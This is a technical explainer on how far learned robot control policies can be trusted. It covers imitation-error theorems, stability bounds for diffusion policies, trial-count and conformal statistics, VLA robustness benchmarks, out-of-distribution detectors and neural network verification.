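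Zhang and colleagues prove in general that long enough chunks keep the error in operation within a fixed multiple of the training error, provided that the plant is stable without control and the policy would stabilise whatever plant its predictions imply. This holds even if the implied plant is quite wrong. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and policy. Chunks longer than this bring little further benefit and make the robot slower to react to a real disturbance.

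The theorem concerns the number of actions the robot carries out before it replans. Predicting a long chunk and using only its first action doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the simulated tool-hanging task from the previous section. They trained networks on 100 demonstrations to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions and varied how many of these the robot carried out. Carrying out a few more actions at a time raised the success rate sharply, while the number predicted mattered much less. The demonstrations came from a trained, deterministic policy that observed the full state, so the benefit can't have come from hidden information or from several styles of demonstration, two other common explanations for why chunks work.

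Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, action chunks made performance far worse. Without one, nothing corrects the state during a chunk, so any deviation keeps growing if the plant is unstable.

### Noisy demonstrations

For plants that need constant correction, the demonstrations have to show what to do after a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works, even on an unstable plant, if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough, which adding noise can achieve.

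In Zhang and colleagues' method, the demonstrator chooses an action, the robot carries out a slightly altered version of it, and the recording keeps the original choice. On the small plant, altering the action by up to 0.15 can move the state up to 0.05 from the target. At x = 0.05, the demonstrator chooses u = −0.25, while the faulty policy u = −x gives −0.05. The policy's error is 0.2 instead of 0.004, so training is much more likely to correct its slope.

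The noise enters through the actions, as the policy's errors do, so it spreads the data most in the directions where those errors grow most. It doesn't have to explore every direction equally, so simple random noise is enough for the proof, provided that the plant and both policies are smooth and the noise isn't too large.

The method records the unaltered action, because a policy trained on the altered one would learn wrong actions. The proof uses noise in only half of the runs. On a nonlinear plant, noise also shifts the average path, so if every run were noisy, the training data would cover too little of the undisturbed path.

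On HalfCheetah, where actions range from −1 to 1, adding noise of about 0.4 to each component still improved the policy when the recordings kept the demonstrator's original actions. Training on the noisy actions instead severely hurt performance. Once there were enough noisy runs, the exact share of clean runs made little difference. With enough noise, the policy did about as well as one trained with DAgger. DAgger repeatedly runs the learned policy and asks the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches, while noisy demonstrations need only one round of recording.

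In these experiments the demonstrator was a trained network, so the action it computed before noise was added was always available. Adding random noise is harder when a person is doing delicate work with a robot hand, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be undesirable. Contact can also break the smoothness assumption, since a gripper's motion changes abruptly when it touches something.

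Both theorems bound an average over starting states, not the worst case. Their constants also depend on how strongly the plant or the demonstrator suppresses deviations, which engineers rarely know for a real robot. The theorems help explain why these practices work, but an engineer would need more information to certify a particular policy.

### A stability bound for diffusion policies

Diffusion policies have a further problem because they need time to remove the noise from each action. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (Lauzier, Girard and Ferland, 2025) studies a faster version that acts after a single denoising step. The action keeps moving toward the demonstrator's while the plant moves, so any analysis must treat the two as one system.

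They model the demonstrated actions as normally distributed around −Kx with standard deviation σ. Denoising moves the action in the direction that increases the logarithm of its probability fastest, and for a normal distribution this gradient is −(u + Kx)/σ². For the small plant with K = 5, this gives

dx/dt = 2x + u
du/dt = −(u + 5x)/σ²

Differentiating the first equation and substituting for u gives

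d²x/dt² + (1/σ² − 2)·dx/dt + (3/σ²)·x = 0

This has the same form as the PI loop, so it is stable exactly when both coefficients are positive. The second is always positive, and the first is positive only when σ² < 1/2, or σ is below about 0.71. In effect, the action follows the demonstrator's law with a lag of σ² seconds. More scattered demonstrations pull the action less strongly toward the right one, so the lag is longer.

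This calculation sets the diffusion gain g and the time scale α to 1. In general, for a plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu with positive A and a stable demonstrator, the condition is

σ < g·√(α/A)

where α is the amount of diffusion time that passes per second of plant time. Denoising 100 times as fast raises the limit for the small plant to 7.1, and denoising 100 times as slowly lowers it to 0.071.

Lauzier and colleagues suggest using the bound to judge the quality of a set of demonstrations. For the small plant, the bound is informative only when denoising is slow. Even actions drawn uniformly from the motor's whole range, regardless of the state, have a standard deviation of 0.58, which is within the limit of 0.71.

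They also propose a condition for plants with several states, but it can accept unstable loops. For example, suppose a plant has two states and no dynamics of its own (A = 0), and a demonstrator makes the state spiral into the target, decaying at 1 per second while turning at 10 radians per second. With g = α = 1, the proposed condition allows any σ, but solving the equations shows that the loop is stable only for σ below 0.1, because a longer lag makes the state spiral outward.

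The derivation also assumes that the network has learned the denoising direction perfectly, so it doesn't cover the imitation errors discussed above. It omits the random noise that diffusion policies usually add during denoising, which would keep the state fluctuating around the target. Lauzier and colleagues leave nonlinear plants, image-based policies and the effect of this noise to future research.

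## What can testing establish, and what changes outside the training distribution?

Engineers rarely know the constants in the imitation-error theorems for a real robot, so they usually judge a learned policy by running it and counting its failures. Testing requires no equation for the plant and works for a network of any size. How far the failure count can be trusted depends on the number of trials and the conditions they were drawn from.

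### No failures in n trials

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. An engineer who sees 300 trials without a failure can therefore put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For any large n, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

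The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not any one policy. If 100 companies each ran 300 trials of a policy that fails 1% of the time, about five would see no failures and report an upper limit slightly below the true failure rate.

The limit on the true failure rate rises with each failure, to about 4.7/n after one failure in n trials and about 6.3/n after two. For the 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial, the limit would be 18% if the rate came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, and about 5% if it came from 960 in 1,000.

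Showing that a robot fails at most once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At a minute per trial, one robot running continuously would need 5.7 years, and 100 robots would need three weeks. Retraining the network creates a new policy, so the testing has to start over.

Most published robot tests are far smaller. If a robot completes ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%, and after 50 it is 6%. *PerturBot* (2026) tested a version of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, in five settings, and reports a success rate of 40 ± 30% in four of them. The rate over all five was 42 ± 14%. It was 52 ± 14% with the simplest of the paper's improvements, a difference that could be due to chance.

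### Where the trials come from

The 3/n limit assumes independent trials from the deployment distribution. Three hundred runs in one afternoon with the same mug under the same lamp are not independent, because the conditions carry over from one run to the next. They provide a lot of information about that mug but almost none about performance under other lamps.

Drawing from the deployment distribution means that starting positions, objects, lighting and instructions come up as often in the test as in use. An engineer who tests the rule u = −3x on the small plant from 300 starts between −0.49 and 0.49 will see no failures. But the resulting 1% limit does not apply to starts between 0.45 and 0.55, where the rule fails half the time.

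The developer also has to finalize the policy before the test. Someone who tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best record has selected partly for luck, and needs fresh trials to measure that version's failure rate.

Simulation makes millions of trials practical, but those trials sample the simulator's conditions, not the real world's. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. That is good enough for choosing between policies, but a limit on the failure rate in simulation does not guarantee the same limit on real robots.

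The mismatch can be extreme. *MESA* (2026) ran π0.5 and two other VLAs, all trained on real robot data, in a new simulator without further training. They completed between 0.2% and 1.8% of the intermediate steps. These scores are too low to rank the models reliably, and they do not show how the models would perform on a real robot.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a model's predictions without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose a network predicts where a gripper will be one second from now, and an engineer wants a margin that contains the actual position 80% of the time.

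1. **Calibration scores.** Run the robot nine times, on runs that played no part in training, and record the prediction error each time. Sorted, the errors in millimetres are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 20.
2. **Quantile.** Add one to the number of runs and multiply by the desired coverage, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest error is 12 mm. (If the product is not a whole number, round it up.)
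3. **Coverage.** On the next run, the gripper will be within 12 mm of the predicted position with a probability of at least 80%.

The proof assumes only that the ten runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it falls among the lowest eight with probability 80%. The margin is valid even if the network is poor, though it will be wide.

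Higher coverage requires more runs. For 90% coverage, the margin is the ninth score, 20 mm. For 95%, the formula gives the tenth score, but there are only nine, so no finite margin guarantees that coverage. The engineer would need at least 19 runs. As with counting trials directly, guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million requires a very large number of runs, in this case at least 999,999.

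The coverage is also an average over all runs. If a fifth of them take place in dim kitchens, the margin could fail in all of those and hold in all the others.

### When actions change later inputs

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) point out in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that data from systems under feedback control often violate exchangeability. The faulty policy from the previous section shows why. It uses u = −x where the demonstrator uses u = −5x, and all the demonstrations lie within 0.001 of the target. On those demonstrations the policy's action is off by at most 0.004, so calibrating on them gives a margin no larger than that.

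Once the policy is in control, though, its own actions determine which states come next. The closed loop is dx/dt = x, so a deviation of 0.001 grows 20-fold in three seconds. The policy's action is then off by 0.08, which is 20 times the largest error in the calibration data.

Calibrating on complete runs of the finished policy avoids this. Each run supplies one score, such as its largest error, and complete runs can be exchangeable even though the time steps within each run are not. But if the robot then uses the resulting margin to choose its actions, for instance by passing closer to obstacles when the margin is small, its behavior differs from that in the calibration runs and the guarantee no longer holds.

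Adaptive versions do not assume exchangeability and adjust the margin as results come in. For a target of 10% misses, one rule widens the margin by 9 mm after each miss and narrows it by 1 mm after each hit. Over 1,000 predictions, the net change in the margin is 10 mm per miss, minus 1,000 mm. If the margin ends within 100 mm of where it began, there were between 90 and 110 misses, whatever caused the errors.

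As Nath and colleagues note, adaptive methods guarantee only a long-run average miss rate. A robot that spends a tenth of its time beside a staircase could have most of its misses there and still meet the 10% target.

### Changing one condition in simulation

Roboticists often test vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A score of 95% on LIBERO is therefore evidence of how well a VLA performs on near-repeats of its training demonstrations.

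*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of these tasks, each altering one of seven factors. *DIVA* (2026) describes the standard protocol, in which a policy trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and runs each variant once. Every factor has more than 1,000 variants, so chance shifts a success rate by no more than about three points. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models tested in *LIBERO-Plus* and for a newer one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

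| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94 | 14 | 6 | 59 | 85 | 69 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 56 | 32 | 80 | 89 | 74 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 2 | 46 | 70 | 69 | 32 |
| ΔWAM | 98 | 61 | 96 | 91 | 87 | 58 |

The four models score within four points of each other on the standard tasks, but their scores range from 2% to 61% when the camera is moved. Some of these moves are large, putting the camera up to twice as far away or far around to one side.

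Much of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage comes from a second camera on the wrist, which the test does not move. Without the wrist camera, its success rate when the main camera is moved drops from 56% to 10%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

Newer models have improved unevenly. ΔWAM nearly solved the changed starting pose, which was the hardest change for five of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested, but it is weaker than OpenVLA-OFT when objects change. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports almost the reverse for its own model, which scored 82% when objects changed and 66% from a new starting pose. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 85% for π0.5. The paper's own model scored half a point lower with image noise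 and 79 points lower with a moved camera.

Training on varied scenes helps with the variations it includes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% from a new starting pose.

### Memorised positions and ignored instructions

In Fei and colleagues' tests, several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved. Zhou and colleagues ran each task 50 times. In one group of ten tasks, π0 and the older OpenVLA never succeeded after the objects had moved, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. When they removed the target, the arm still reached for the target's usual position and closed the gripper there.

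Instructions also often had little effect. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one on a group of object-picking tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell to nearly zero, and it tended to carry out the original task. If each scene in the training data appears with only one task, a policy can reach a low training loss without using the instruction. A high score on reworded instructions can therefore mean that the model ignores them.

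*π0.7* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, tested whether a newer VLA would follow instructions that contradicted the pattern in its training data. The data always showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub, and the test instructions reversed this. The new model followed the reversed instructions much better than its two predecessors, which mostly kept to the familiar pattern.

### Newer and harder tests

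*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Every disturbed run had a matching clean run with the same task and random seed, and the study took 93,800 runs in total. Depending on the model, the success rate was 79% to 97% in clean runs and averaged 40% to 63% under disturbance. π0.5 fell from 97% to 63%, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 from 95% to 57%, and CogACT, which generates its actions by diffusion, from 94% to 58%.

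Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, and the models kept about a third of their clean success on average. They kept about half when actions were delayed and 78% when irrelevant objects were on the table. Results varied widely between models. With a blurred image, one model kept 69% of its clean success and UniVLA kept 2%. Stronger blur also reduced success more. π0.5 kept 67% of its clean success under mild blur, 36% under medium blur and less than 1% under strong blur.

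Real conditions rarely change one at a time. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes and found that two changes together hurt performance more than expected from their separate effects. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs under selected combinations. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of change to 2.9 with three.

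Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty-two disturbances can form 1,540 different sets of three, and 300 trials of each would take 462,000 runs.

Xiao and colleagues also paired familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones with similar demands. The models averaged 33% on the familiar tasks and 7% on the unfamiliar ones. SimpleVLA-RL, which reportedly scored 99% on LIBERO, scored 8% across both kinds of task.

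### Tests on real robots

The most careful comparison of diffusion policies is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The Toyota Research Institute team pretrained diffusion policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them for individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. They ran the tests blind and in random order, with 50 real or 200 simulated runs for each combination of task, policy and condition.

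Success fell on most tasks when conditions changed, but pretraining made the policies more robust. The pretrained policies were significantly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks in ordinary conditions, and better on 10 in changed conditions. The team designed the tasks to be hard enough for success rates of around 50%, so the comparisons are more informative than the rates. The intervals apply only to the networks tested, and retraining could give a different result.

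The Gemini Robotics Team tested policies on a two-armed robot, changing one thing at a time. Its best policy's performance fell least when an irrelevant soft toy was added, even a large one, more when a coloured cloth was placed in the background, and most when the instruction named an unfamiliar object. In simulated runs, the policy often went for a familiar object instead, such as a banana when asked for a pink brush.

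*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested robot policies with a camera position absent from the training data. A policy trained on several other camera positions hung headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts, and an improved version succeeded in 14 of 30. The 95% intervals for these success rates are 7–34% and 30–64%, so the improvement is uncertain. On an easier task, the improved policy moved a laptop lid correctly in all 30 attempts, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

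### Generalist models in new places

Some models do keep their performance in new places. *π0.5* (2025) describes versions of the π0.5 model trained on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested in mock homes that were not in their training data. Performance rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well as a comparison model whose training data included the test homes.

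Without data from other robots and the web, the model did much worse, even when it had trained in the test homes. Physical Intelligence reports that the full model put 83% of objects of familiar kinds in the right place and 94% of objects of unfamiliar kinds. Unfamiliar objects are unlikely to be easier in general, so the sample was probably small or happened to include objects that are easy to grasp.

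Its successor π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it succeeded in 80% of attempts to fold shirts with a large two-armed robot for which it had no folding data. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with that robot, succeeded in 81%.

*WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 82% for its own model and 66% for π0.5 on six real-robot tasks when object positions, lighting and backgrounds were changed. Both models had trained on demonstrations of these tasks.

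General-purpose AI models have also begun to control robots without robot-specific training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark. The model averaged 22%, three percentage points more than the best public robot policy. It succeeded 60% of the time on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, while no public policy reached 1%. However, it never succeeded on another task that one of those policies completed 90% of the time.

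A model's average score is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular new task. The π0.7 paper adds that when training data is this large and varied, it is hard to tell which tasks are really new.

### Assumptions that engineers can check

Classical methods also fail when conditions change. Suppose a conventional picking system locates objects with a fixed camera. If somebody turns the camera by 10 degrees, an object one metre away appears about 17 centimetres from its true position, and the gripper misses it. Many VLAs would handle this change at least as well. But the designer of the conventional system had to write down the camera's position and angle, and an engineer can check them at any time by photographing a marker at a known point.

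A controller can check some assumptions while it runs. Tube MPC for the small plant assumes that pushes are no larger than 0.05 per step. If the state is 0.30 and the action is −0.9, the model predicts a next state of 0.15. If the measured state is instead 0.22, the push was 0.07, which exceeds the assumed limit, and the controller can raise an alarm at once.

The theory also lets an engineer calculate a controller's limits without running it. For example, the LQR controller for the small plant tolerates a delay of about 0.25 seconds. For a VLA, the engineer has to test each delay and count the failures.

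Some classical assumptions are harder to monitor. A robot may have no sensor that can detect a glass door missing from its map, and measurement noise can hide a small error in the model. An alarm may also come too late, because the controller can measure a push only after it has happened.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

For a learned policy, the main assumption is that conditions resemble the training data. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to check this. It computes an anomaly score for each observation and raises an alarm when the score is too high. The score may be the distance between the network's internal representation of the current image and those of the training images, or the disagreement among several separately trained networks. It can also be the spread of the actions that a generative policy samples for the same observation, but a policy that can pass a pillar on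 either side will have a wide spread even in ordinary conditions.

Conformal prediction can set the threshold. An engineer records the highest anomaly score in each of 99 ordinary runs and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. The next ordinary run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

This does not limit how many failures the detector misses. To limit those, the engineer would need examples of failures that are exchangeable with future ones. The engineer can collect such examples for a known change, such as a moved camera, but not for changes that nobody has thought of. Scores can also be badly wrong on unfamiliar images. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the models assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

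A more basic problem is that a policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones. π0.5 did well in homes that were not in its training data, so an alarm for every new home would stop the robot where a generalist model is most useful. In one of the TRI team's simulated tasks, a pretrained policy never moved from its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs under normal conditions. This failure did not appear when the team changed the conditions.

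Even a perfect detector would provide less than the check in tube MPC, where a theorem guarantees that the real state stays inside the tube as long as the pushes stay within their bound. No theorem guarantees that the policy will succeed in a scene that resembles the training data. Trials can show that at most 1% of runs fail when the detector raises no alarm, but this is an average over the conditions in those trials.

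Detectors can still prevent failures if the robot has a safe response and enough time to use it. With the faulty policy u = −x, a detector could raise an alarm when the state reaches 0.002, twice as far from the target as any demonstration went. That leaves about 5.5 seconds to switch to a working controller, such as u = −5x, before the state passes the recovery limit of 0.5.

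## How much can be proved about the trained network itself?

Trials and detectors treat a policy as a black box, but an engineer can also read every weight in the network. Neural network verification uses the weights to try to prove that a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. A verifier looks for either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output is not in Y. If it runs out of time before finding either, it is unknown whether the property holds.

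The input set usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier computes bounds on the output instead.

### Bounding the output

Many networks consist of weighted sums and the function ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The simplest verification method, interval propagation, works out a lower and an upper limit for each neuron in turn. Take a network in which two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second:

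ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

The true output is always 0. Interval propagation bounds each neuron between 0 and 1, then subtracts as though the two could vary independently. The largest difference is then 1 − 0 and the smallest is 0 − 1, so the output bound is [−1, 1]. This bound is sound, but too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.1.

Linear relaxation, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at most

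(x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 1/2, x cancels and the upper bound is 1/2. The lower bound is −1/2 by the same argument, so the interval is half as wide as before. The α-CROWN version searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

Branching on the sign of x makes the linear bounds exact. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, and if x is positive, both output x. The neurons are linear in each case, so the linear bounds give a difference of exactly 0. Interval propagation would still return [−1, 1] for the positive half.

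Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that leading verifiers combine the two techniques. These verifiers compute linear bounds, split the input set or a neuron's two phases into separate cases wherever the bounds are too loose, and process many cases in parallel on a graphics card.

### Why the worst case is hard

Every neuron whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Good bounds let a verifier discard most of them, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

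The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle called 3-SAT asks whether a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. Let each variable be 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(C − A − B)

outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable needs a second term, A − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1. Now add up the terms for all the clauses and variables. The total is zero for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays above zero would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

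Typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition. It adds a way to use the information from each neuron split when computing the bounds. The table gives its results on five sets of problems.

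| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
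| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The tools have become much faster at checking the aircraft networks. Checks of some of these properties originally took days or never finished, but α,β-CROWN settled each one within two minutes.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but the verifier proved all 18 of its properties, which allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to the whole image. If the input set is small enough, most neurons stay in one phase, and the verifier needs little branching even in a large network. Transformers, the type of network inside most vision-language-action models, multiply internal values together, and linear bounds on products are often loose. The transformer test left out images that a simpler method could already verify, so 123 out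 of 200 understates the success rate on ordinary images. But these transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One classifier in the competition got 84% of test images right, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It reached the 1,000-second time limit on another 7%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design got 57% right, with 35% certified.

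Verifiers can be wrong. Many assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounding errors. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one tool and a single such answer from the winner. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but hardly any known counterexamples exist in that set to expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

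### From one output to a closed loop

Proving that a robot stays safe requires more than a bound on a single action. The verifier also needs an equation for the plant, and it must compute the reachable set, which is every state the closed loop can reach from the given starting states. The usual method computes a set that contains all possible next states, then repeats the computation from that set.

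Any looseness in the bound at one step carries over to the next. In the small plant's step form, x⁺ = 2x + 0.5u, a network that computes u = −3x halves the state at each step. If the state starts within 0.1 of zero, it is within 0.025 after two steps. Interval propagation treats x and u as independent, so its bound is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 after one step and about 1.2 after two, far beyond the recovery limit of 0.5.

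Linear bounds preserve the relation between the state x and the action u. If they guarantee that u is always within 0.02 of −3x, the bound on x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, then 0.04, then 0.03, and approaches 0.02.

The shape used to store each reachable set can also make the verifier's estimate too large. Suppose a plant with two states rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, and the verifier stores each reachable set as an upright square. A rotated square fits only inside a larger upright one, so the width grows by a factor of about 1.41 per step. After ten steps the stored square is 32 times its original width, although the true set hasn't grown.

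A verifier can avoid some of this by bounding several steps at once or by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces. Nath and colleagues point out that both methods require more computation and that the bounds still become very loose as the network grows. In 2025 they put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters.

Closed-loop tools have since become faster, but they still work at about that scale. Akinwande and colleagues built a verifier that bounds the plant and the network together and can split the set of states partway through a run. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, 10 to 50 time steps and controllers of about 50 to 500 neurons. The tool proved six of the eight specifications that appear to be true. For the four problems with false specifications, it computed reachable sets.

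One proof concerns a car-like vehicle with a 500-neuron controller, which has to arrive near a target after 50 steps. The new tool took 79 seconds, while an older one took four and a half hours. The proof covers starting positions in a square 0.05 units wide and a range of only 0.01 in heading and speed. No tool in the comparison could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 192 neurons, or a docking spacecraft with four state variables and 512 neurons. All the proofs apply to step-by-step approximations of the controlled systems, so they don't cover what happens between steps.

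By comparison, the vision-language-action model OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters. Nath and colleagues verify a small controller that follows the generative model's plans, and don't try to verify the model itself. A later section describes this method.

### Controllers trained with a Lyapunov function

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function covers unlimited time, because the verifier only has to show that the function falls in a single step from every state in a region. For the small plant, two neurons are enough:

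u = 1 − ReLU(3x + 1) + ReLU(3x − 1)

This is the rule u = −3x, limited to the range −1 to 1. Use |x| as the Lyapunov function and split the states where the neurons switch:

- Between −1/3 and 1/3, the action is −3x and the next state is 0.5x, so |x| halves.
- Between 1/3 and 0.5, the action is −1 and the next state is 2x − 0.5, which is positive but smaller than x. The negative side is the mirror image.

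So |x| falls from every state other than zero within 0.5 of the target. The certified region is the whole recoverable region.

For a plant with several state variables, developers can use one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function, V. They train the two together to reduce violations of the decrease condition, then use a verifier to look for remaining violations. If V decreases everywhere in the set where V is below some level c, no trajectory can leave that set, so the set serves as the certified region.

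One set of problems in Ladner and colleagues' competition tests this on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor has six state variables, and the whole network has 275 parameters. The task in each problem is to determine whether the stability condition holds in a ring of states between two levels of V. The two best tools proved it for 68 rings and found counterexamples in the other 12, so training alone had not ensured the condition everywhere. Another small network replaces the quadrotor's equations in this test, so a proof applies to the real machine only if someone also bounds the difference between that network and the machine.

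In a second set of problems, a network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters defines a safe set for a plant with two to six state variables, and the verifier has to check the forward invariance condition over the entire bounded state space. The best tools proved 6 of the 12 cases and refuted the other 6.

### Noise and repeated denoising

A generative policy takes random noise as an additional input, and this noise is unbounded because it is drawn from a normal distribution. A verifier therefore has to choose a bounded set of noise values and accept that some samples will fall outside it. For example, a policy that generates a chunk of 16 actions with seven numbers each needs 112 noise values. To contain 99% of the samples, a box has to run from about −3.9 to 3.9 in every dimension. Halving this box once in each dimension would produce about 5 × 10³³ smaller boxes.

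The property may also be false. Soh and Lim's argument implies that if a policy often passes a pillar on either side, some of the noise in that box makes it hit the pillar. A verifier could then at best add up the probability of the noise for which it can prove the action valid. That would give a rigorous success rate for one observation, but not a guarantee for every sample.

Denoising makes the bounds looser because the network runs repeatedly on its own output. Suppose each step corrects an action at distance a from its target by −0.5a, halving the distance. Ten steps reduce a distance of 1 to about 0.001. Interval propagation treats the action and the correction as independent, so its bound grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and reaches about 58. Linear bounds are much tighter, but each step still adds error. A policy with ten denoising steps that replans 30 times runs its network 300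 times, and the bounds have to pass through every run.

Researchers have so far had to simplify the models to verify them. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) verifies diffusion planners that used few denoising steps, generated shortened trajectories and drew noise only at the start. This still took considerably longer than verifying generative adversarial networks, which produce a trajectory in one pass.

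*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) replaces the usual large denoising network with a small one. A separate, fixed component first reduces the observation to a short list of numbers. The verifier takes a small set of values around that list and bounds the actions that can result, and training penalizes wide bounds. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the bounds start from the short list rather than from the camera image.

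### Sets that nobody can write down

Faster computers and tighter bounds would help with all of this, but a verifier also needs a precise definition of the input set. This is easy for the aircraft networks in the table because their inputs are five numbers that describe the aircraft, so a property can begin "if the other aircraft is at least this far away". For a robot with a camera, an engineer might want to prove that the arm stops whenever a person is within reach, but nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a person within reach.

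The usual substitute is a proof that covers every image in a small box around one known image. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, letting each of the 3,072 values rise or fall by one brightness level gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, which all look the same to a person. If someone in the picture takes a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than one level, so a proof about the original image doesn't cover the new one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that most work in the field had concerned this kind of local robustness.

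Even where it applies, local robustness only means that small pixel changes don't alter the output much, or don't alter the chosen label. The output may still be wrong. For example, a policy that always outputs u = 0 is perfectly robust to input changes, but it lets the small plant's state grow without limit. Robustness can also be undesirable, because a distant hand may occupy only a few pixels and the robot ought to react to it.

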